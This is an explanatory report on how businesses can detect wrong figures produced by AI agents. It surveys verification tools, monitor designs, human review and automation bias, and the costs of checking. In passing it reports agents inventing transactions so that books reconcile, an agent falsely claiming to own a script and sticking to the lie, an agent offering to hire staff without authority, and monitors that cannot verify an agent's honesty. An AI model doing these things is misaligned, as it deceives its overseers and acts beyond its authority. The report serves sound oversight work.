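Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) tried to measure the cost of errors in money in *Priced, not passed*. They generated the accounts and tax filings of fictional Brazilian companies, planted errors in them and had agents look for them. A missed error costs the amount the company can expect to pay for it, and a false alarm costs R$250 (Brazilian reais) of an accountant's time. If the agent misses a tax credit that the company wasn't entitled to, the company may have to repay the credit plus a fine of 75%. With a 15% chance that the tax authority catches it, the expected cost is 0.15 × 1.75 times the credit. That is R$10,500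 for a R$40,000 credit but only R$105 for a R$400 credit, which is less than the cost of one false alarm.

Measuring an agent's results in money can change the conclusion about whether it helps. The researchers added an agent to a strong rule-based checking program and tested the combination on 60 fictional companies. The agent found nine more real errors but raised 123 more false alarms. The combination cost more than the program alone at 45 of the 54 companies where the two differed. Yet it saved an average of R$679 per company, because the nine errors were worth about R$7,900 each. The saving is small enough that it could be due to chance, and it disappears if a false alarm costs more than about R$581. The fines used in the calculation follow Brazilian law, but the chance of being caught is an assumption, so a company would have to use its own numbers.

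None of the memo study's rates are weighted this way. Its software counts an error in sales per square foot the same as an error in total sales, although few investors would change their minds over the first.

### How people do on the same work

An agent that gets 1.5% of its claims wrong might still be more accurate than the analyst it replaces. The memo study didn't test this, because no analysts wrote memos on the same companies.

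Benchek and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between human experts and AI models. They gave 20 of their accounting tasks to independent experts who hadn't seen them and who got only the instructions and the files. The experts' answers matched the reference answers on 19 tasks and differed on three criteria in the other. The researchers sent that task back for revision, so the reference answer may have been wrong instead of the expert's. Even if those three differences are counted as errors, the experts met about 99% of the 276 criteria across the 20 tasks, while the best model met 56.4% on the full test.

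That gap exaggerates the experts' advantage in everyday work. The researchers chose companies on which models did badly, and used the experts to confirm that each task had a single defensible answer. A tired bookkeeper with forty invoices left at the end of the month would probably do worse than these experts. For research reports, AllMind cites Deep FinResearch Bench, a test in which professional analysts' work scored 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI reports scored 2.31. The analysts' lead is narrower here, but the scale measures the quality of the whole report, not how many of its figures are wrong.

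Models may already outperform accountants on simpler work. In 2025 the accounting-software company Digits tested 19 models on sorting 17,792 real transactions into the right accounts, and none reached 70% accuracy, according to Public Accountant. *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a later Digits test, in which frontier models did better than outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers. Digits entered its own competing product in the test, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The result is still plausible, because models don't get bored sorting thousands of transactions, as accountants do. Choosing an account for a payment is also a much smaller job than closing the books, which can require an accountant to notice that $23,500 is missing from both records.

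## Which checks catch a wrong figure before the agent acts?

The law firm's two records agreed because both left out the same $23,500. The errors a check can catch depend on what it compares the figure with. The table shows how five checks, from the simplest to the most demanding, perform on the engraving shop's wrong quotes. The shop breaks even at $59.79 and usually charges $68. Its range test accepts any price within 50% of $68, or $34 to $102.

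| Wrong quote | Range test | Unit and date test | Comparing inputs with live prices | Re-running the calculation | Deriving the price again from live sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45.00, guessed | Missed | No inputs to test | No inputs to compare | Nothing to re-run | Caught |
| $45.00, used the plain cube's price | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| $53.61, left out shipping | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
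| $53.61, used last month's price | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| $10.65, took the price of one cube for the price of a dozen | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |

Re-running the calculation catches none of these quotes because the agent never made an arithmetic mistake. Three of the checks have nothing to examine when the agent guessed the price. If the software treats that as a pass, a quote from an agent that never opened a price list passes more easily than one from an agent that opened it and misread a row. The software should hold back any quote that arrives without inputs.

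### Ranges, units and periods

A range test, which Moonwell lacked, is easy to run and needs no source to compare the figure with. If the shop narrowed its range to within 20% of $68 ($54.40 to $81.60), the test would stop every wrong quote in the table. But a range can go out of date. If the supplier raises its price from $52 to $70, the shop's break-even price rises to $78.35. The narrow test would then allow a price of $75, which loses $3.25 a cube, and block $89, which would keep the shop's usual margin.

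Unit and period tests check a figure's labels rather than its size. They matter because a number can appear in the right document and still describe something else. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call this "right number, wrong account" in *NumTrace*, which tested agents on 540 questions about US company filings. One question was how many shares of the video-game company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A program that only searched the filing for "256" would accept the answer.

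The agents also confused units and periods. Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of dollars in a JPMorgan pay table as thousands of dollars, which turned $542 into $0.54 million. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave a figure from Microsoft's first-quarter report as the year-end total for debt due within a year, reporting $7.8 billion instead of $9.2 billion.

Across the three agents, 95% to 99% of the numbers that the researchers could score matched their sources digit for digit. But 5% (GPT) to 15% (DeepSeek) had the right digits or arithmetic and the wrong meaning. These errors made up 68% to 82% of the claims that failed any check. They include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, but without those cases the share is still 54% to 72%. Totals for a group of related investment firms were the hardest, and more than half of the claims about them had this fault.

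A check on units may require information that isn't printed next to the number. Investment managers reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in whole dollars after that, so a program has to use the filing date to determine which unit applies.

The checking program can be wrong too. Zhu and colleagues' first scoring program marked 29% of Claude's claims as having the wrong meaning. After they corrected 18 kinds of fault in the program, the share fell to 6% for the same answers. A business that relied on the first version would have held back many correct figures.

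### Live records and repeated calculations

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing and explaining every difference. It catches out-of-date figures if one record is live. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the current share prices of ten large companies. Its answers were off by 210% on average, and none came within 5% of the real price. It put Amazon at $3,400 when the shares traded at $254.21, probably because it was repeating a price from before Amazon split its shares. When the researchers supplied the live prices, the model repeated all ten correctly.

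Reconciliation misses an error that appears in both records. It also fails if the agent can write to one of them, as happened with the models that invented transactions to make the books agree. The shop should compare its agent's figures with a bank balance or a supplier's price that the agent cannot edit.

As with the plain-cube price, re-running the agent's calculation doesn't show that it was the right calculation. In one wrong answer that Guan and colleagues studied, the agent had been asked how Walmart's operations in the US and abroad had performed. It queried the wrong income table and reported that income outside the US had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Anyone who repeated the calculation on the same table would get the same figure and might take the match as confirmation.

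### Tying a number to its record

Proof-Carrying Numbers, the 2025 proposal by Solatorio of the World Bank, ties each number to a record before a reader sees it. It works in four steps:

1. The model requests data, and a data service returns a record. For Philippine economic growth in 2024, the record holds the country, the year, the name of the measure, the value 5.69201612823412 and an identifier, 0328.
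2. The model writes its answer and puts the number inside a tag that carries the identifier.
3. A separate program looks up the record by its identifier and compares its value with the number in the tag, under a rule fixed in advance.
4. The screen shows a mark next to a number that passed and a warning next to one that failed. A number without a tag stays visible but gets no mark.

In the demonstration, the model wrote 5.69%. The rule required an exact match, so the screen showed a warning, even though most readers would call the number correct. A rule that allows rounding to two decimal places would accept it. Solatorio suggests the data's publisher could also publish the rule, such as an exact match for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

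The rounding rule is looser than it looks because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. Rounded to whole numbers, the recorded 5.692 and 6.4 both become 6, so a model that wrote "6.4%" would pass.

The rule for approximate numbers, which need a word like "about", lets a number differ from the recorded value v by up to max(δ, ρ|v|), where δ is a fixed amount and ρ is a share of the value. If the recorded value is 5.7%, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 5%, the allowed difference is 0.285 percentage points, because 5% of 5.7 is more than 0.1. The rule then accepts anything from 5.415% to 5.985%, so "about 5.5%" passes and "about 6%" narrowly fails.

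The program that displays the answer adds the marks, so a model can't create one by typing a tick next to a number. Solatorio proves that a number gets a mark only if it matches the record in its tag under the chosen rule.

The proof doesn't cover the sentence around the number. If a model writes that Vietnam grew by 5.7% and tags the Philippine record, the numbers match when rounded to one decimal place, so the reader sees a mark. This fault was very common in the company filings. A reader could find it by opening the record's details, but has little reason to do so after seeing the mark.

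The protocol also doesn't guarantee that the source is right or that the model reasoned well from it. It doesn't yet cover calculated numbers such as totals and ratios, so in the shop it could mark the supplier's $52 but not the break-even price of $59.79. It also depends on the model to add the tags, and Solatorio gives no figures on how reliably models do so. The protocol controls what a reader sees, which is of little use when an agent sends a payment. The payment software itself would have to refuse any amount without a valid record.

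### Deriving the figure a second time

The most demanding check is to recalculate the figure from a separate source, without relying on the agent's calculation. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a system that does this for company accounts. The system uses XBRL, a format in which companies label each reported number with its meaning, period and unit. Many filings also use XBRL to show which lines add up to which total.

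Suppose a model states Apple's total operating expenses for 2025. The system finds the formula in the filing or a list of standard definitions, without using the model's answer. It then takes the labelled values, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, and adds them to get $62,151 million. It accepts the model's answer if it differs from this total by no more than half a unit in the last digit the company reports, here half a million dollars. If the system can't establish the formula or find a value, it abstains, neither accepting nor rejecting the answer.

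Hall and colleagues tested the system on answers from six models to three sets of questions. Among the answers they could confirm as right or wrong, it never accepted a wrong one. For comparison, they had a language model judge whether each answer was correct. On a set of 600 questions, the judge accepted 456 wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

The benefit depends on how often the answers are wrong. On the same 600 questions, GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers. The system rejected all three, along with 37 correct ones, while the judge let one wrong answer through. Some of the false rejections came from mistakes in setting up the check, such as comparing a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with data for 2026. These 600 questions also suited the system, because the researchers had built them from the same kind of labelled relationships that it uses for checking. It abstained on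 only a few of them, but on about 18% to 51% of questions in the other two sets, depending on the model.

FinVerify, the framework by Guan and colleagues, adds tests for other faults. The researchers sorted the 190 wrong answers described earlier into five kinds and wrote a test for each.

| Kind of error | Wrong answers | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | 3 | Was the source public by the date in the question? |
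| Source fidelity | 145 | Is each number in the quoted text, and does it match the company's labelled data? |
| Comparability | 8 | Do the numbers share a period, unit, company and accounting basis? Is the answer in the unit requested? |
| Accounting integrity | 2 | Does the calculation give the stated result, and do the parts add up to the reported totals? |
| Financial-model fidelity | 32 | Does the formula match the standard definition, or the one in the question? |

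A language model first fills in a form with each number's quote, period and unit. Ordinary software discards any quote that it can't find in the source, then runs the tests that apply. It accepts an answer only if all of those tests pass, and rejects it if any test proves a violation. Otherwise it abstains. The formula test uses the formula given in the question, even where a textbook would use a different one. For example, if someone asks for revenue divided by the average of two years' property, the software checks that the answer uses that average.

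The researchers tried this on 357 answers from financial agents, including the 190 wrong ones.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 190 | 46.8% |
| Language model as judge | 155 | 120 | 56.4% |
| FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 76.7% |

FinVerify stopped most of the wrong answers, but it also held back 98 of the 167 right ones, and nearly a quarter of the answers it accepted were still wrong. The comparison probably makes FinVerify look better than it is, because Guan and colleagues derived the five kinds of error from the same answers they tested it on, and the judge couldn't see the filing tables that FinVerify used.

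Its results on other questions suggest that such a check is only as useful as the outside data it can draw on. When companies' labelled data was available for calculating totals, 99.8% of accepted answers were right. When the check had only a short passage and a table, as in the TAT-QA set, the share was 92.1%, slightly below the judge's 93.1%. The shop can fetch a supplier's price, but it has no second source for how many cubes it will sell next month.

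### Who should decide and who should compute?

A system has to identify the type of question before it can check the answer. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested which component does each job best in a financial assistant. They compared Mistral-7B with Laya, a much smaller model that can only choose among fixed options.

Laya routed 51 of 60 questions (85%) correctly, for example to a live price lookup or a calculation from stored accounts. Simple keyword rules routed 65% correctly and Mistral 52%. Mistral sent "What is AMD's stock price right now?" to the stored accounts and gave that choice a 97% probability of being right. Mistral was better than Laya at judging the tone of a sentence, scoring 93% against 88%.

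A Mistral model with 12 billion parameters made no better decisions overall than Mistral-7B. DeepSeek-R1-8B, which reasons before it answers, did better than both, but it took about ten times as long per decision as Mistral-7B and still chose the right path less often than Laya.

Ordinary code was the obvious choice for arithmetic. Python got all 100 financial calculations right, while Mistral-7B got 29. GPT-5 got 49 of the 50 it tried without code and with hardly any reasoning, so a business with a strong model gains much less from having code do the arithmetic.

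An answer could still be wrong when the path and the arithmetic were right. For a question about how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, Laya chose the right path, and Python correctly calculated that revenue had risen 7.6% to $7.10 billion. But the figures came from a sample file about AMD, another chipmaker. The assistant's final check passed the answer because its numbers matched the assistant's own notes. The same thing happened with a question about Alphabet. Comparing the company name in each note with the name in the question would have caught both errors.

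### When every answer uses the same wrong number

Another common check is to ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. This can expose a guess, because guesses tend to vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for the same person. But repetition is unlikely to expose an outdated source, because if the shop's agent reads last month's price list five times, it will probably quote $53.61 each time.

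Rajpurohit and colleagues ran a test with 60 questions about company filings. For each question, they took a passage that contained the answer and made a copy with the key figure raised or lowered by 18% to 27%. Mistral-7B then answered each question five times from each version.

With the original passages, on average 55% of the answers to each question agreed, and the most common answer was right half the time. With the altered passages, agreement was 59% and the most common answer was never right. Agreement was never high in this experiment, but it gave no warning of the errors because it didn't fall when the most common answers all became wrong.

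The researchers then compared two checks on the altered passages. One accepted an answer if its figure appeared in the passage given to the model, and it caught 35% of the errors. The other required the figure to appear in the original passage, and it caught 77%. On 40 questions answered by DeepSeek-R1-8B, the reasoning model, the first check caught 68% of the errors and the second caught 90%. Reasoning didn't help the model recover the true figure, since its most common answer was right only 3% of the time.

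A check against the altered passage can only catch a figure that isn't in that passage, so it passes any altered figure the model copies. The check against the original passage missed 23% of Mistral's errors because the wrong figure appeared elsewhere in that passage. To catch those errors, it would also have to test what the figure referred to.

The 77% and 90% are upper bounds because the researchers knew that the original passage was correct, while a business's second source may be out of date, wrong or missing. They also used small, compressed models and extracted the figure from each answer automatically, so the exact percentages may differ for a current agent. An independent source should still have the advantage, because reading a passage alone cannot reveal that it is wrong.

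### A second model as the checker

A language model can check things that are hard to write as rules, but its mistakes are hard to predict. The judge that accepted 456 of Llama's wrong answers was far too lenient. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, a judge running on Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 247 correct answers on a similar set of 600 questions. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested many models on finding errors in financial statements. Many found the planted errors, but the false alarms ranged from none to nearly every clean statement. A business would have to test its checker on statements it knows to be correct, as well as on ones with errors.

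If the second model resembles the agent and relies on the agent's reports, as the manager in Project Vend did, it may repeat the agent's mistakes. A business could limit the model's role by using programs for every rule that a fixed test can settle, but it then has to decide which rules those are. Code can test whether a firm has kept its records for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is adequate takes judgment.

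Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can sort rules this way. Four models from three companies labelled 832 conditions, which included parts of the EU's AI Act and US securities guidance. Their labels matched almost perfectly on clear cases but not on regulations. Of 231 conditions from regulations, GPT-4o labelled 41 as ones a program could settle, and Llama-3.1-70B labelled 145 that way.

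The models agreed more often on the 73 rules of a credit agent already in use, but there they tended to make the same mistakes. All four said that a program could settle 41 of the rules, and they were wrong about seven of those. They were therefore right about 83% of the 41 rules, compared with the 67% of all 73 rules that a program could settle.

One rule forbade the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer had given it. A program can't check compliance by reading the database's consent field, because the agent fills in that field itself. The shop would have the same problem if its agent could tick a box labelled "supplier price checked". The log of the agent's tool calls would be better evidence.

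Rhodes then tried a stricter filter, which accepted a rule only if a program could settle it from records the agent can't write and the program's result didn't change when someone reworded the record. Of the 20 rules it accepted, three were still wrong. That is hardly more accurate than the models' unanimous vote, and the filter leaves many more rules for a model to judge. The study used older models and a single agent's rules, so current models may sort rules better. A small business would probably find it simpler to have a person sort the rules once, before the agent starts work.

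### Uncertainty estimates

An agent could also state how confident it is, so that the software stops it when confidence is low. In the programming contracts described earlier, though, models overestimated their chances. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied how such estimates change during a long task. At every step, the agents gave the probability that they would eventually succeed, and the researchers compared this with a crude forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far.

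In simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, the crude forecast did better. The model Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success by about 12 percentage points in the first ten steps and overestimated it by 42 points in the last ten. For Llama-3.1-8B, higher confidence was associated with failure. Both models were, on average, about 85% confident in their first mistaken action, and after a mistake they completed the task only 8% to 10% of the time. A rule that stopped the agent below 75% confidence would probably have let many of these mistakes through.

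When agents had to look up answers in encyclopedia articles, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence separated successes from failures better than the step count did, but it was too high at every step. Gemini answered 72% of the questions correctly and the older Qwen2.5-32B answered 66%, yet Gemini's stated probabilities were further from its actual success rate. So a business can't assume that a more accurate model also estimates its own accuracy better.

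None of these tasks involved prices or payments, and most of the models were small. Still, the results suggest that a business should use an agent's stated confidence to decide which figures to check first, but never to skip a check. To find out whether the stated confidence is useful, the business could record it for a few hundred figures and compare it with how many turned out to be right.

### Monitors without enough context

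Andon Labs used language models to monitor its vending agents while they worked. To save money, it gave each monitor only a short stretch of messages at a time, and it overlapped the stretches so that a conversation wouldn't be split at an important point. The monitors looked for obvious harm or misbehaviour and reported it immediately.

The company acknowledges that in many cases this system couldn't verify whether an agent was telling the truth. A short stretch of messages may not include the price list or earlier order needed to check. For example, an agent's claim that a cube cost the shop $40 looks normal whether or not it is true.

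Andon Labs therefore also gave the agents' histories to a reasoning model from time to time, in much longer overlapping pieces. This review can reveal that an agent contradicted itself weeks apart and can help prevent the next mistake, but it happens after the customer has received the price or the shop has placed the order.

A longer history isn't always enough either. One agent, running on GPT-5, told an employee that it had a script for filling shopping carts on Amazon, and gave the script's name and inputs. It had no such script. A monitor that read every message might have found the story consistent, since the agent stuck to it under repeated questioning. A simple program could have caught the false claim by checking it against the list of tools the agent could actually use. Instead, an Andon Labs employee became suspicious and kept asking.

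## Do people who review an agent's figures notice the errors?

The Andon Labs employee who exposed the invented Amazon script already doubted it, but someone who approves forty quotes in a morning usually doesn't doubt any particular one. This can lead to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A shop owner with this bias might remember paying $52 for a cube, see the agent's price of $45, and assume it reflects a discount.

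People also miss errors when no AI is involved, so not every missed error is a case of automation bias.

### Errors in other people's spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets for errors. On average, they found 60% of the errors. In an earlier experiment, described in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students looked for eight planted errors, and Panko tried to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63%, or about five of the eight.

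Reviewers catch some errors far more often than others, which an average doesn't show. Panko cites a 2004 study by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest ones, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. This limits how much a second reviewer can help. Two people who each have an independent 60% chance of catching an error will both miss it 16% of the time, but if each has a 10% chance, they will both miss it 81% of the time.

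Omissions are especially hard to find. The $53.61 quote leaves out shipping, but every number in it is correct, so a reviewer who checks each one finds nothing wrong. Panko also argues that reviewers are overconfident because they remember the errors they caught but don't know how many they missed.

### Wrong figures from an AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Bias in the Loop*, using figures that supposedly came from an AI. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant had to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the wrong figures by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of task.

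| Error in the AI's figure | Similar error in the engraving shop | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Writing $25 for $52 | 82% |
| Right table, but the wrong year or category | Taking the plain cube's price | About 77% |
| Breaks a rule in the instructions | Adding 3% to the cost when the fee is 3% of the price | 31% |

Participants caught fewer than half of the errors that broke a rule, which is worse than guessing at random, even though they had both the source table and the rules on the screen. They were also bad at recognising a correct figure when that took expertise. Only 21% correctly judged BlackBerry's figure, which was right but required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity to confirm.

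Half of the participants were offered a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The offer made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus was too small. Attitudes towards AI mattered more. People who viewed it favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

Every participant saw the AI's figures, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made with the tables alone. It measures how well people catch errors in AI output, but not how much of their failure to catch them is due to automation bias.

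Experts seem harder to mislead on their own subject. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice changed their minds about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. It corrected a wrong judgment 29 times and overturned a right one 38 times (7% of all assessments). Similarly, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that West Point cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. These rates can't be compared with the 60% for spreadsheets, because both studies counted changed minds instead of errors found.

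A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), also supports this. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on work from their own field. Panko, however, cites a 1993 study in which experience with spreadsheets made reviewers faster but no better at finding errors. Both findings could be true if knowing the subject matters more than knowing the software. A bookkeeper who has paid the cube supplier for years might then be a better reviewer than an Excel expert who hasn't.

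### Arguing with the agent

A reviewer who doubts a figure may ask the agent to justify it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI assistant that the researchers had told which answer to argue for.

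When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. So people learned which assistant to trust only when they got feedback. The shop's owner rarely gets such feedback on a quote.

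Conversations were also much more persuasive than a plain statement of the assistant's answer, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. The questions were deliberately hard, and people got only 47% of them right in a trial run, so many participants had little knowledge to weigh against the assistant's claims. Still, an owner who doubts the $45 would do better to check the price list before asking the agent about it.

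### Do workers check at all?

The researchers in these experiments asked people to judge the AI's answers, but many people at work use AI output without checking it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

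These answers are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI output, so the two-thirds may include people who once sent an unchecked email. The survey doesn't show what share of figures goes unchecked. More than half of employees also said they avoid revealing their use of AI and present its output as their own, so a manager who reviews a colleague's forecast may not know that a language model generated the numbers.

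### Are exact numbers more convincing?

The decimals in "$45.00" could also discourage a reviewer from checking. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a price-guessing game with 163 people, in which participants preferred advisers who gave more precise estimates, such as $63 instead of $60. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, the researchers attribute this to people taking precision as a sign of confidence.

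Whether reviewers notice an error may depend on who gives the number. In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) told 112 people the retail price of a DVD drive and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, people's guesses were closer to an exact price ($4.70 below $29.75) than to a round one ($8.20 below $30). When a computer program reported the price as an average across shops, there was no real difference ($8.10 below $29.75 and $7.60 below $30). Zhang and Schwarz argue that people expect a human speaker to have a reason for being exact but don't expect this of a program.

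An agent is a program that writes like a person, so this result doesn't settle how people treat its numbers. Later marketing experiments did use information attributed to AI, and consumers rated it more highly when its numbers were precise. But nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers miss more of an agent's errors when the wrong figures look exact.

Rounding might help reviewers for a different reason. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), people given news stories with rounded numbers were later better at approximating the precise values than people given the precise numbers. A review screen could show a rounded summary, such as "$50,000 of credit for $1,000", above the exact amounts. This might have made the Happy Hour deal harder to approve.

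### When people did stop an agent

Both agents running Anthropic's shop were ready to go ahead with the contract for January onions. The staff member who stopped them was not a formal reviewer but happened to know about the Onion Futures Act. The law is popular trivia, so it was probably in the model's training data, but neither agent mentioned it.

After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, offered a staff member $10 an hour to act as a security officer. Another employee stopped the hire by pointing out that Claudius had no authority to employ people. Anthropic adds that the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

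At Andon Labs, a customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to MIT's computer science laboratory that asked about licensing terms and described the vending business as a "B2B services company" with a client. Andon Labs reports that a human reviewer rejected the email and it was never sent. It doesn't give the reviewer's reasons, but anyone who knew that the business sold snacks had enough reason to reject the email without checking the customer's budget.

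In each case, a person caught the error without having to recalculate anything, by using knowledge of the world or the business that the agent lacked or failed to apply. Plausible errors are harder to catch. Moonwell's reviewers approved the price feed even though it was missing a multiplication. These are only a few cases, though, and companies can report only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

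They also come from small operations. Andon Labs could read almost every customer conversation because it had only seven machines. At a conference in June 2026, Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, warned that AI can produce so much work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*).

### Designing a better review

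A business could show the reviewer the inputs and formula behind each figure. For the cube quote, the screen would show (52 + 6) / 0.97, the date of the price list and the row that the $52 came from. The reviewer could then spot a missing shipping charge, which they couldn't see from the price alone. But participants in the emissions experiment missed many errors even though they all had the source in front of them. Nobody worked without the source, so the experiment doesn't show how much seeing it helped.

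Sources can also reassure people who don't read them closely. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. People trusted answers less when the citations were random, so at least some of them noticed that the sources didn't fit. The study didn't measure whether people caught errors.

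Reviewers could instead write down their own estimate before they see the agent's. This should weaken anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. The pathologists, the cadets and the students who talked to the AI assistant all answered first, and some of them still switched to wrong answers. The studies didn't compare them with people who saw the AI's answer first, so they don't show how much the method helps. It probably works best for someone who already has a rough idea of the answer, like the owner who remembers paying $52.

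The effort of rejecting a figure also affects which mistakes reviewers make. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). If missed errors do more harm than false alarms, rejecting a figure should take no more work than approving it. Beck and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, having one group judge the figures and another correct them.

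They also propose planting known errors throughout the work to see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose a company plants 50 errors among its agent's quotes and its reviewers catch 35, or 70%. If they also find 14 real errors, there were probably about 20 real errors in total, and the reviewers missed about six. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The company would also have to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

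Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, especially when an agent is good enough that real errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) provides some evidence for this from an AI model that checked briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

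People probably need feedback on planted errors to learn from them. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start, apparently without telling them the figures were wrong, and this didn't make them better at catching later errors. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people relied much less on the bad assistant once they saw the correct answers. So a reviewer who approves a planted error should hear about it right away.

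Finally, a business could send people only the riskiest cases, which would give them more time for each one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, with an AI flagging the cases. The simulation assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When it lowered this rate to 60%, Panko's average for spreadsheets, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Combining this with ordinary review raised the number to 24, partly because ordinary review can find errors in cases the AI didn't flag.

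*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians using software that withholds some of its advice and leaves those cases to them. Bad advice did less harm, but the clinicians missed more real problems (false negatives). A business that filters what its reviewers see should therefore also have them check a random sample of the figures it doesn't show them.

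## How much checking is worth its cost, and where should an agent be stopped?

A business that can't check every figure has to choose which ones to check. Whether a check pays depends on the chance p that the figure is wrong, the share d of errors that the check catches, the loss L from an error that nobody catches, and the cost c of the check. The check catches an error with probability p × d and then saves L, so on average it pays when

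p × d × L > c

Suppose 1.5% of an agent's figures are wrong, which is within the range found in the memo study, and a check that costs $0.50 catches 80% of the errors. The probability that a check catches an error is then p × d = 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.012, so the check breaks even if an error would cost 0.50 / 0.012 = $41.67. The quote of $45 a cube would have cost the engraving shop $574. If errors in large quotes typically cost that much, each check saves 0.012 × 574 = $6.89 on average, almost 14 times its price. If they typically cost $2, like the shop's mistake with the 3% fee, the check loses money.

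L is the amount lost to the error, not the size of the order. If a $5,000 payment is $20 too high, the shop loses $20. The shop can't know in advance how wrong a particular figure is, so for L it has to use the average loss from errors in figures of that kind.

A second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors are left to find. In this example, about 0.3% of figures are still wrong after the first check. If a second check costs $0.50 per figure and catches 80% of those errors, it breaks even when a missed error costs an average of 0.50 / (0.003 × 0.8) = $208.33. The break-even is probably higher if the second check resembles the first, since it will tend to miss the same errors.

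### The cost of false alarms

Checks also stop correct figures, and someone has to spend time clearing them. If f is the share of correct figures that the check stops and a is the cost of each false alarm, the check pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × a

Suppose the check stops 5% of correct figures and each false alarm costs $10. Out of 1,000 figures, 15 are wrong, and the check catches 12 of them. It also stops about 49 of the 985 correct ones. The checks cost $500 and the false alarms $492.50, for a total of $992.50. To break even, catching each of the 12 errors has to save an average of $82.71, about twice as much as without false alarms. About four in five alarms are false, so a reviewer may also get used to dismissing alarms.

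If a better model halves the error rate, the check catches six errors per 1,000 figures but the false alarms cost about the same, so the break-even loss rises to about $166. A business can therefore drop some checks on small amounts as its agent improves, but applying this reasoning to large amounts is risky.

### When the average misleads

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a year from an account that holds $20,000, and 1.5% of the payments are wrong. Of every 1,000 errors, 999 cost $10 and one empties the account. The average loss per error is 0.999 × $10 + 0.001 × $20,000 = $29.99, which is below the break-even loss of $41.67. Checking every payment would cost $5,000 a year and save only about $3,600, even with no false alarms, so under the rule the business shouldn't do it.

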